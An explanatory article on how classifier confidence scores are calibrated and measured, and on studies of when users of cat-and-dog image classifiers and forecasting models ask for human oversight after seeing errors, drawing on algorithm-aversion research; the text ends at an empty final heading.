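# Human-in-the-loop oversight of automated classifiers, and when people ask for human input after model failures

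## Classifiers, confidence scores and human review

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it may label a photograph as cat or dog, an email as spam or not spam, or a loan application as likely to end in repayment or default. Classifiers can process far more cases than people can, but they make mistakes, so organisations often keep a person in the process. The design is called human-in-the-loop if that person can check, correct or decide individual cases before the outcome is final. People who work with a classifier, or whose cases it sorts, may also ask for human involvement, particularly after a failure. How much the person can contribute depends partly on the confidence score, a number that usually comes with the classifier's answer.

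The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive shares that add up to one. The category with the largest share becomes the answer, and that share becomes the confidence score, which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. For example, if the logits are 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the answer is cat, with a confidence score of 88%.

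This arithmetic does not tie the 88% to how often such answers are right. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and someone has to count them to measure it. Suppose two classifiers each get 80 cases in 100 right, but one reports 80% confidence on every case and the other reports 99%. Going by the scores, a person would expect about twenty errors from the first and one from the second. All twenty of the second classifier's mistakes are high-confidence errors, which are wrong answers with high scores.

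### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the agreement between reported confidence and actual accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define the perfect case as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right, and the same holds for every other score. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on a set of days, of which only 70% turn out wet. That model is overconfident. A model is underconfident if its scores are lower than the share of answers it gets right.

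The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. Here is an invented classifier with 100 answers:

| Confidence range | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
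| 50–70% | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

ECE = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.11 = 0.095

Reported confidence therefore differs from accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points. The last row, with the highest scores, matters most to someone checking this classifier. It contains eight wrong answers, while the scores would lead a reader to expect two or three.

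Three weaknesses of ECE affect how to interpret the results below. It doesn't distinguish underconfidence (the first row) from overconfidence (the other two). It also depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 answers go into a single bin, the same classifier has an ECE of 0.075, the difference between its mean confidence of 0.835 and its accuracy of 0.76. Finally, a classifier can have a low ECE without its scores being useful. One that reported 76% confidence on every case and got 76% of them right would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help a reviewer choose which cases to check. The scores would have to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a separate property called discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better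 than chance.

### Why classifiers stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

A cat-and-dog classifier has no "neither" category, so when it is given a picture of a fox, softmax still divides all the probability between cat and dog. An even split would at least indicate uncertainty, but standard training does nothing to produce one. It rewards the network for separating the cats and dogs in the training set and doesn't penalize extreme scores on other images.

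The problem is provable for ReLU networks, a large family whose units pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in a single region, where the logits grow roughly in proportion to α. If one logit grows as 2α and the other as α, softmax gives the leading category 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5, and the figure approaches 100% as α increases. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens in almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the network. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose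 pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. For photographs, the evidence comes from experiments.

One remedy is to train with outliers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes a method that adds training examples belonging to none of the network's categories and trains the network to spread its scores on them more evenly across those categories. Hendrycks and colleagues then tested how well low confidence identified images from outside the categories. With the threshold set to catch 95% of those images, the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for a classifier of small photographs in ten categories. With a hundred categories it fell from 62.7% to 38.5%, which is still high. The outliers also have to be varied. A classifier trained with noise-distorted images as outliers memorised the noise pattern and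 did no better on new anomalies, whereas a large collection of real photographs helped even with kinds of image it did not contain.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's studies used a calibrated model built in roughly this way. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues describe it as a network trained with outliers and a modified objective, and the uncalibrated model as a standard network trained without either.

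The other remedy corrects the scores after training, without changing the network. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, T, which the developer fits on labelled cases kept out of training. With T = 2, the score for "cat" in the earlier example drops from 88% to 73%. Division does not change which logit is largest, so the prediction is still "cat" and accuracy stays the same. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a rising step function that maps reported scores to observed frequencies. Nizri and colleagues applied it to a network that forecasts rain in Australia and reduced its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy barely changed (79.5% before, 79.7% after).

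Rescaling takes little computation and works well on familiar data, but it is much less effective on unfamiliar inputs such as the fox. In the ReLU example, setting T = 2 only moves the point where confidence reaches 99.3% from α = 5 to α = 10. Hein and colleagues point out that no such adjustment of the output can detect these inputs.

### From the 2017 finding to present models

The belief that deep networks are overconfident goes back largely to Guo and colleagues, who compared a small five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one on the same images. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration was also worse in wider networks, in those using batch normalisation (a technique that steadies training), and in those with weaker penalties on large weights.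 Guo and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, though they do not claim to have shown causes. A network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still improve on its training objective by raising its confidence in them. In one run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

This finding no longer holds in general for image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three older designs and three that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, all from the early 2020s) on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling then cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. The newer models'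 calibration appeared to improve on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offset some of their initial underconfidence. Under severe corruption, rescaling fitted on clean images left EVA worse calibrated than it was with no correction. The pattern also did not carry over to medicine. After Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to images of skin lesions, calibration error again rose together with classification error.

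Large language models can now also serve as classifiers, with the developer describing the categories in a prompt instead of supplying training examples. Confidence scores can be taken from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of each label, or the prompt can ask the model to state a figure. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared these methods for open-weight models on five text collections with between 3 and 151 labels. Mean expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, depending on the method. These results are poor, since assigning 100% confidence to every answer would have given an ECE of about 0.28 in the same tests. The plain label probabilities did only a little better than that, at 0.22.

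The best-calibrated method on average had the model answer first and then choose one of five verbal grades, from "not at all" to "completely confident". Its ECE was 0.15, but its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the label probabilities. This trade-off is awkward for human review because the scores that are better calibrated on average are worse at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Some combinations avoided this trade-off (one model with nine billion parameters reached an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.79). Cook and Song did not try temperature scaling, which they expect would help.

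Stated confidence varies just as much among commercial models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models and scored the stated probabilities by the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak because the two models both scored 0.103. Five of the fifteen did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% each time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Many of the questions were deliberately strange, such as asking for the fifth word of a chapter in a novel, so the figures do not carry over to routine classification.

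Other evidence supports the older view that neural networks are overconfident. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, report that language models often state high confidence in false answers, and in two models they traced the inflated confidence to a small set of internal components. The later training that teaches a model to follow instructions is a commonly suspected cause, but *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that calibration was worse after such training in five of eight pairs of models and better in three. An organisation can therefore no longer safely assume that a particular classifier is overconfident, or assume the opposite, and has to measure calibration on the kind of cases the classifier will handle.

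### Forms of oversight, and who asks for it

Human involvement can take several forms. In the most demanding, a person must confirm each answer before it takes effect. In the second, a person monitors the classifier and can intervene, but its answers otherwise stand. In the third, someone reviews aggregate results, such as last month's error rate for each category, rather than single cases. This can lead to a better classifier but comes too late for the cases already decided. By the definition above, only the first two are human-in-the-loop. Systems can combine these forms, most often by sending low-confidence cases to a person and letting the others through.

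*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) classes both monitoring and intervening as run-time oversight, distinct from oversight during design or later inspection. An overseer can intervene by overwriting a decision or changing the system's inputs, or can delegate the intervention to someone else. The line between approval and monitoring blurs in practice. In the paper's workshops, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to oversee the automatic grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

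It also matters who wants the human input. When a bank uses a classifier to predict whether applicants will repay, the loan officer who works with its output every day is the user. The reviewer, who may well be the same loan officer, checks that output and can override it with another answer. The applicant is the decision subject. A user sees many cases and can learn where the classifier seems to fail. A reviewer who receives only selected cases sees a skewed sample of its work, and an applicant usually knows one outcome and no score. A user who says that the classifier needs human input may be judging its competence, or may want to take over the hard cases. An applicant who says the same may want someone to hear about circumstances that the form didn't cover. In the study by Meyers and colleagues, participants were both users and reviewers. They approved or overrode labels on pictures of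 cats and dogs, and the task had no decision subject.

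## What users said about a classifier that was confidently wrong

In the cat-and-dog experiment, which Meyers and colleagues published in January 2025, each participant worked with one classifier and then wrote about the experience. People who had the uncalibrated model wrote more often that it needed human input, and more often that it had done worse than they expected. These results don't establish that the model's confidence let people down and made them want a person involved. The limits come from how the task worked and how the written answers were converted into percentages.

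### The task

Meyers and colleagues recruited 134 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to the calibrated or the uncalibrated model. They excluded four who failed a quiz on the instructions or left every label unchanged, leaving 130. After two training rounds, participants did ten rounds for money. In each round, they had 15 seconds to approve or override the classifier's labels on 15 pictures of cats and dogs. The classifier mislabeled an average of three pictures per round, for an accuracy of about 80%.

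The border around each picture was green if the confidence score was 80% or higher and yellow if it was lower. A score of 81% therefore looked the same as one of 99%, so participants could not judge calibration in the strict sense. They could notice whether the yellow borders tended to fall on the mistakes, which is closer to discrimination. The uncalibrated model gave high confidence scores whether it was right or wrong, so its green borders were little evidence that it was right.

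Each participant received $3 plus a bonus that started at $10 and shrank by $0.25 for every picture still mislabeled at the end of a round. Someone who approved everything would have lost about $7.50. Participants saw their results and remaining bonus after every round, so they found out that they were missing errors even if the borders didn't show where.

All the pictures were of cats or dogs. Training with outliers mainly helps with animals that are neither, but Meyers and colleagues left those out to concentrate on the confidence display. The experiment therefore tested the calibrated model on ordinary cases, which were not the main use its developers had in mind.

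### From written answers to codes

Afterwards, participants answered four open questions about their interactions with the algorithm, its accuracy, its reliability, and the strategy they had used to monitor it. Each answer had to be at least thirty characters long. No question mentioned expectations or human involvement, so participants who raised either subject did so unprompted. However, a participant who never brought up human oversight may still have thought that a person should check the labels.

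Two raters read the answers without knowing which model each writer had used. They turned recurring points into a list of codes (short labels, each for one kind of remark) and sorted the codes into groups and broader themes. Then they reread the answers and marked every code that applied. They discussed disagreements until they agreed, and a third rater broke ties. This method, called thematic analysis, draws its categories from the text instead of fixing them in advance as a questionnaire does.

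The human-in-the-loop code covered statements that the model required additional human input and oversight. One user thought the model was good enough for a first pass but wrote that it "needs [human] supervision since it makes too many mistakes". The code does not distinguish between wanting a person to confirm every label and being happy with occasional monitoring. It also records a judgement about the model, although Meyers and colleagues later describe the result as a desire for human input. A user can think a tool needs supervision without wanting to supervise it or wanting more people hired to do so.

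To check the coding, four raters, including the tie-breaker, each recoded the answers to two questions. For every major group of codes except the miscellaneous one, their agreement exceeded 75% on at least one question. This is a modest standard, because raw agreement is high for rare remarks even when raters mark them by chance. Two raters who each marked 10% of answers at random would agree on 82% of them. The check also measured agreement only on groups of codes, so it is unknown how reliably different raters would recognise a call for human input.

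### What differed between the two models

The table shows the main results, which Meyers and colleagues report only as percentages. In their wording, "54% less" could mean a fall of 54% or a fall to 54%, so the last two columns show both readings as the number of mentions with the calibrated model for every 100 with the uncalibrated one.

| Kind of remark | Calibrated model, as printed | Mentions if the change is *of* this size | Mentions if the change is *to* this size |
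|---|---|---|---|
| Needs human input or oversight | 54% less | 46 | 54 |
| Expectations not met | 56% less | 44 | 56 |
| Expectations met or exceeded | 40% less | 60 | 40 |
| Negative emotion | 50% less | 50 | 50 |
| Distrust | 47% less | 53 | 47 |
| Trust | 300% more | 400 | 300 |

Some of the other figures suggest that "X% less" means a fall to X%, not a fall of X%. Codes about whether users understood the model's decisions appeared "59% less" with the calibrated model. Of the two codes in this group, remarks about low understanding appeared "30% less", and remarks about high understanding hardly differed. The total can't have fallen by 59% if neither part fell by more than 30%, but it could have fallen to 59% if remarks about low understanding fell to 30%. The method also fits this reading because it uses ratios. Meyers and colleagues looked for codes that appeared less than 70% or more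 than 130% as often with the calibrated model. However, they also report that users called the calibrated model ready for the task "100% less" often, and they mark this as a difference, although a fall to 100% would be no change. The paper may mix the two ways of counting.

The ambiguity hardly matters for the human-in-the-loop code, because the two readings, 46% and 54%, are close. It matters a lot for comments about expectations. Users of the uncalibrated model wrote more about both unmet expectations and met or exceeded ones. If the printed figures are falls *of* 56% and 40%, complaints make up a smaller share of the comments about expectations from calibrated-model users than from uncalibrated-model users. If they are falls *to* those figures, complaints make up a larger share. The printed results therefore don't show which group was more satisfied on balance.

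Both kinds of remark may have become rarer because calibrated-model users had other things to write about. They mentioned the colours or the confidence levels 176% more often and the bonus 400% more often, and they described learning something about the task or the model 267% more often. One of them might use an answer to explain how yellow borders led to the errors, while another participant would give general impressions. Meyers and colleagues don't report how much each group wrote, so there is no way to correct for this. It could also explain part of the drop in calls for human input.

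Remarks that the classifier's accuracy was high were about equally common in the two groups, as were remarks that it was low. Users of the calibrated model gave neutral verdicts 214% more often, remarked on low reliability 54% less often, and noted 430% more often that the model was accurate when confident. One participant estimated that green borders were right about 95% of the time and yellow ones wrong about 95% of the time. These results fit the idea that users objected less to the number of errors than to not knowing where they were. Meyers and colleagues explain the similar accuracy ratings differently, suggesting that people who have seen only one classifier have nothing to compare it with.

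The groups also did not differ in all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. A theory paper from the same laboratory, *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), describes it as a bias towards abandoning a machine once it makes an error. One participant in the experiment considered the classifier fairly reliable but would accept only near-perfect reliability in a tool for personal use. Such remarks were no more common with the uncalibrated model, which made high-confidence errors, so all-or-none thinking probably doesn't explain the difference in calls for human input.

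### How much the difference can bear

Without counts, we can't tell how easily chance could have produced the result. Suppose each group had 65 people, and 13 called for human input with the uncalibrated model but only 6 with the calibrated one, which is 54% fewer. Even if the choice of model had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. If the numbers were 26 and 12, the percentage would be the same, but the chance would be about one in eighty. Meyers and colleagues ran no significance tests on the codes. They acknowledge that a single answer could count under several codes and that adding up four answers per person could inflate the totals further.

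The raters' code for unusable answers gives a rough idea of the noise. These answers were mostly unintelligible text or dictionary-style definitions that looked like the work of bots. They were also less common in the calibrated group, with a printed figure of 53%, and Meyers and colleagues attributed the difference to random error. That may well be right, but the figure for human input is almost the same. Of the 41 codes, 25 differed by more than the 30% threshold, which a drop from three mentions to two would have exceeded.

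The bigger gap in the argument is between unmet expectations and the call for human input. Meyers and colleagues don't report how many people wrote about both. If, for example, 20 users of the uncalibrated model complained about unmet expectations and 20 called for human input, these could be the same 20 people or 40 different people, and disappointment could explain the call only if the groups overlapped. Even an overlap wouldn't show which came first, since someone who has decided that a classifier needs watching may then describe it as a disappointment. The one participant they quote on supervision gave the number of mistakes as the reason and did not mention confidence.

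Lost bonus money may by itself explain some of the negative emotion and distrust. The written answers come from a larger data collection, and Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues report its ratings and task scores in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2024). Participants did better with the calibrated model, so those with the uncalibrated model presumably lost more of their bonus. Over the rounds, participants also rated the calibrated model more highly for its performance and for how well it served its purpose, and they became more willing to rely on it. Ratings of how well they understood the model's workings did not differ between the two models. Because both papers draw on the same data collection, these results do not independently confirm the written answers.

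The task itself may also have shaped the remarks. Users of the calibrated model described checking every picture by hand 53% less often, and one wrote about correcting the pictures on which the model was less than 80% confident. Participants with the uncalibrated model had good reason to look at all 15 pictures in 15 seconds, and doing that ten times would have taught them that the classifier needs a person. Participants were already the human in the loop, since Meyers and colleagues paid them to find the errors. Those who mentioned the need for human supervision may have been describing the job they had just done or asking for more supervision than they were able to give, and the code covers both.

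Users also called for a better classifier. Remarks that the model needed more training or improvement were 42% less common among users of the calibrated model than among users of the uncalibrated one. Oddly, users of the calibrated model said 200% more often that their model was not ready. There may have been very few such remarks, and the counts are again missing, so we can't draw a firmer conclusion.

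The experiment suggests that people who worked with a confidently wrong classifier brought up human oversight more often without being prompted, and the direction is the same under either reading of the percentages. A more direct test would ask people beforehand how well they expect the classifier to do, then ask afterwards how well it did and how much human involvement it should have, and compare each person's answers. Research on the psychology of expectation and error gives some reasons to think that unmet expectations are linked to wanting more human involvement.

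### When the classifier flags every mistake

If people wanted a human involved only because of high-confidence errors, they should stop wanting one once a classifier marks all its errors as doubtful. At the same conference, Harris, Capiola and colleagues reported an experiment in which every wrong label had a yellow border (*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*). The task was much the same, with 15 pictures per round, 18 seconds to check them, and five rounds after the practice. Five labels in each round were wrong, so accuracy was 67%, compared with 80% in the experiment by Meyers and colleagues. The bonus started at $5 and again fell by $0.25 per error.

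One group saw only pictures of cats and dogs, and the classifier got some of them wrong although it was trained on both. The other group also saw squirrels and other small mammals, and the classifier made errors only on those. Harris and colleagues had told participants that the model could classify only cats and dogs, and a menu under each picture let them change the label to "cat", "dog" or "other". The researchers expected people to judge the classifier more kindly for failing on an animal it wasn't trained on. The final sample was 130 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk.

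| Measure | Errors on other animals | Errors on cats and dogs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well it performs (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.14 | .127 |
| How well it serves its purpose (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.81 | .728 |
| How clear its workings are (1–5) | 3.18 | 2.85 | .039 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 3.60 | 3.51 | .729 |
| Errors corrected per round (of 5) | 4.25 | 4.57 | .001 |
| Seconds to correct an error | 9.10 | 9.65 | .026 |

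The expectation held for only one of the four ratings. People who saw errors on other animals found the classifier's workings clearer because they could explain its errors. They wrote that it handled cats and dogs well but failed on anything else. Participants in the other group had to guess at a reason, such as the lighting, the angle or the breed. With six comparisons, though, a p-value of .039 is weak evidence, and only the difference in corrections would remain significant after a strict adjustment for the number of tests.

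That difference went against the prediction. The group that found the classifier easier to understand corrected 85% of its errors, and the other group corrected 91%. Harris and colleagues suggest that people may have become complacent because the classifier flagged all of the unfamiliar animals. This is not entirely convincing, because it flagged all of them for the other group too. They also mention a trade-off between speed and accuracy, which fits the shorter times, and acknowledge that such a small difference could be spurious. Both groups left some errors uncorrected, even though every error had a yellow border.

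The ratings for willingness to rely on the classifier are more informative. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 4, even though the confidence display had pointed to every error. Two of the ten statements behind this rating relate closely to human oversight. One is "I really wish I had a good way to monitor the decisions" of the algorithm, and the other concerns whether the participant would be comfortable if the algorithm acted without monitoring. Harris and colleagues report only the combined score, so the answers to these two statements are unknown.

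In their written answers, some participants said they would rely on the classifier as long as someone supervised it. Others would rely on it because it flagged its mistakes, while others wouldn't trust it because it made mistakes. Many looked at the yellow borders first and then went over the green ones anyway. One had noticed that only the low-confidence labels were wrong and still "ended up checking all the pictures anyway". Another who checked every label thought that doing so defeated the purpose of the algorithm. A participant also described the classifier as "good for a relatively insignificant task but not for something very important".

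Harris and colleagues quote these remarks without counting them, so their frequency can't be compared with the figures from Meyers and colleagues. The remarks show that people call for supervision even when the classifier makes no high-confidence errors. Some users want a human check because of the errors themselves, and a better confidence score would not change that.

### Confidence and accuracy varied separately

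Everyone in that experiment had a classifier that flagged its errors, so it can't show what false confidence adds. The laboratory had already tested this in a small experiment in which 23 people each worked with four classifiers. Each classifier labelled either 10 or 14 of 15 pictures correctly and put a yellow border on either one picture or five. The number of borders made no significant difference to how many pictures ended up with the right label when the classifier was accurate, but it did when the classifier was inaccurate. Participants did worst with the inaccurate classifier that showed only one border. One of them wrote that its greater certainty made its decisions harder to review. Participants also took longest to correct this classifier's errors, though not significantly longer than with the inaccurate classifier that showed five borders.

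A scoring mistake weakens this result somewhat. In one round with the confident, inaccurate classifier, the software counted two wrong labels as correct and penalised people who fixed them. This was the most important condition, and the mistake would have made performance in it look worse than it was.

A later experiment by the same group, reported in *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), supports the pattern. Each participant again worked with several classifiers that varied in accuracy and confidence, and this time participants also rated their trust. In most comparisons, they rated the classifier with high confidence and low accuracy as less trustworthy, and they trusted it less. They also performed worse with it and took longer. Because they each saw several classifiers, they had a basis for comparison, which Meyers and colleagues thought the participants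 in their own study lacked.

False confidence thus seems to do most harm when the classifier is often wrong. The models in the experiment by Meyers and colleagues were about 80% accurate, between the two levels in the earlier test (67% and 93%), so false confidence may have done less harm there than it would with a poor classifier. Later work has focused on trust, task performance and decision time, and has not followed up on the calls for human input. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* also mentions a comparison using pictures from outside the trained categories. Participants noted that the standard networks were confident whatever the picture showed, and that models built to allow for unknown categories did better on the familiar categories.

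## How errors and failed expectations lower confidence in a classifier

People have expectations of a classifier before they start working with it, if only that it can tell a cat from a dog. When it mislabels a picture, the effect on their confidence depends on whether they notice the error, how bad it seems, and whether they think the classifier could have avoided it. A mistake on a blurred photograph may not affect their confidence, but calling an obvious cat a dog may make them doubt every other label, including the correct ones. Researchers have studied each part of this process, though mostly with statistical forecasts or office software and without confidence scores.

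### What people expect, and how an error breaks it

According to expectancy violation theory, which comes from research on communication between people, unexpected behaviour draws attention and prompts people to evaluate it. It therefore affects their opinion more, for better or worse, than the same behaviour would if they had expected it. The expectation confirmation model, a similar theory from information systems research, links satisfaction to the gap between what users expected and what they experienced, as summarised in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019). Under both theories, a classifier with 80% accuracy should disappoint someone who expected 95% and please someone who expected 70%.

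The perfect automation schema is the belief that automation should work without error. All-or-none thinking is its extreme form. Someone who only expects too much can lower their estimate of the machine after an error, but an all-or-none thinker has no lower estimate to settle on and gives up on the machine.

A confidence score adds an expectation about the individual case. Any wrong label disappoints a user who hoped for a right one, but a score of 55% at least serves as a warning. A wrong label with a score of 99% could disappoint the user twice, because both the label and the score were misleading. This is an inference from the theories, and the results of Meyers and colleagues fit it but don't test it. A direct test would show people the same wrong labels with high or low scores and ask after each one how far it fell short of what they expected.

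### What happens when people watch a model make mistakes

Algorithm aversion means choosing a human judge over an algorithm that is at least as accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that errors cause it. Across five studies, 2,367 participants chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In three studies, the forecasts used application data to estimate how well business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, the forecasts estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The human forecaster was the participant, except in Study 4, where it was a participant from Study 1.

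Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both, or neither before they chose. Study 2 showed everyone both. Participants saw the true result after each forecast, so they could see the size of every error. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the states. Of the 741 people who saw both kinds of forecast, 610 saw the model do better.

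In all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen a person's forecasts and could compare them. The difference between the two groups corresponds to a correlation of 0.38 in Study 1 and 0.23 in Study 4, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It shrinks further when participants who saw the person outperform the model are excluded, and in the smaller airline study it is then no longer statistically significant (p = .111). Seeing a person's errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the person.

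The table shows some of the opinions behind these choices. Study 3a was the smaller airline study and Study 3b the larger.

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Confidence in model, Study 1 (1–5) | Confidence in model, Study 3b (1–5) | Exact ranks expected from model, of 50 (3b) | Exact ranks expected from human, of 50 (3b) | Model compared with expectations (3a, 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 3.75 | 30.4 | 16.7 | 3.12 |
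| Human only | 3.17 | 3.61 | 25.2 | 8.4 | 3.32 |
| Model only | 2.49 | 3.34 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 2.99 |
| Both | 2.63 | 3.36 | 15.8 | 8.6 | 3.11 |

The last column comes closest to the unmet expectations that Meyers and colleagues coded. Participants rated the model's performance against their expectations, from much worse (1) to much better (5). Those who had watched only the model gave an average rating of 2.99, almost the midpoint, which differed significantly only from the average among those who had watched only a human. People therefore turned away from the model without reporting, on average, that it had disappointed them. However, they gave these ratings after making their choice, and by then they may have remembered their expectations as lower than they had been.

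Without any experience of the model, participants in Study 3b expected it to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, far more than its actual rate, which was equivalent to 6. But they did not expect perfection, and watching the model lowered their estimate to about 15 and their confidence by 0.4 points. These changes look more like a correction that was too small than the collapse that all-or-none thinking would have produced, although a few people may have given up on the model entirely without this showing in the averages.

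Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people choose human forecasts because they think humans are more likely to forecast perfectly. In every condition of Study 3b, participants thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Even among participants who rated the model's chance of a perfect forecast above their own, 55% of those who had seen it forecast chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

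"Algorithm Aversion" concludes that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. The confidence ratings support this, since watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. Estimates of exact ranks don't show the same contrast, because they fell by about half for both. Familiarity may also explain part of the difference. People know their own judgement from long experience, so ten or fifteen practice forecasts tell them less about themselves than about a model they have never seen. In Study 4, the human was a stranger rather than the participant.

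Lower confidence does not fully explain the choices either. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform, so something other than expected accuracy must also have influenced them.

### The belief that algorithms can't learn

People may judge a machine more harshly than a person partly because they expect it to repeat its mistakes. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tested whether this belief reduces trust. They told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had evaluated personality traits with 80% accuracy. On seven-point scales, the psychologist averaged 4.99 for trust and 5.77 for perceived ability to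 learn from mistakes, compared with 4.62 and 4.48 for the algorithm. The difference in perceived ability to learn statistically accounted for part of the difference in trust.

In a further experiment with 400 people, some participants read that accuracy had been 60% over the first three months, 70% over the first six and 80% over the first year. Others read only the 80% figure. Evidence of improvement raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00. Trust in the psychologist stayed about the same (4.96 and 4.97), so the two were then trusted about equally.

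The comparison does not separate improvement from current accuracy. If accuracy was 70% over the first six months and 80% over the whole year, it must have been about 90% in the second half. The improving algorithm was therefore also more accurate by the end of the year, which is a good reason to trust it more. But the same figures did not increase trust in the psychologist, so participants probably weren't responding to current accuracy alone.

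Reich and colleagues think people are often wrong to believe that algorithms can't learn. But the belief is correct for a classifier that its developers trained once and then left alone, because it will give the same picture the same label until someone retrains it. A user who sees such a classifier make an error has good reason to expect the same error again, and could sensibly ask for a person to check similar cases.

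### Replications, and when people prefer algorithms

Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b because similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results. With 1,036 participants, it confirmed the effect but found it to be small. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two more experiments on a statistical prediction task. The aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger. It occurred when the AI's error was larger than the error people expected from a human, not merely when the AI did worse than people had expected of it.

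Unmet expectations may not lead directly to a wish for human involvement. Two users may be equally disappointed with a classifier, but the one who thinks a person would have done better has more reason to ask for human input. Almost anyone given enough time can beat 80% accuracy at telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, so participants in the experiment by Meyers and colleagues may have been disappointed with the classifier and also wanted a human involved. A classifier that forecasts rain could disappoint its users just as much without making them want a human forecaster.

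Earlier research that Reich and colleagues review found that people accept algorithms more readily for objective questions than for subjective ones, and for practical choices than for those about enjoyment. In one experiment they describe, people forecasting calls to a call centre relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve.

In their first study, Reich and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would trust a human expert or an algorithm more, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the algorithm). The average was 34 for recommending a disease treatment and 26 for predicting personality traits. Participants preferred the human in both cases although they had seen no errors, so a preference for a human doctor or psychologist can be explained without a failed expectation. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people who had not seen any of the forecasts tended to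 prefer the model.

People's confidence in their own ability also affects whether they rely on a model. In Study 2, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the other groups had. These participants chose the model less often because they were more confident in their own forecasts, while their confidence in the model was about the same. Across studies, people were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Users who find a task easy may therefore want to take over from a classifier they would accept on a harder task.

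### Setting expectations in advance

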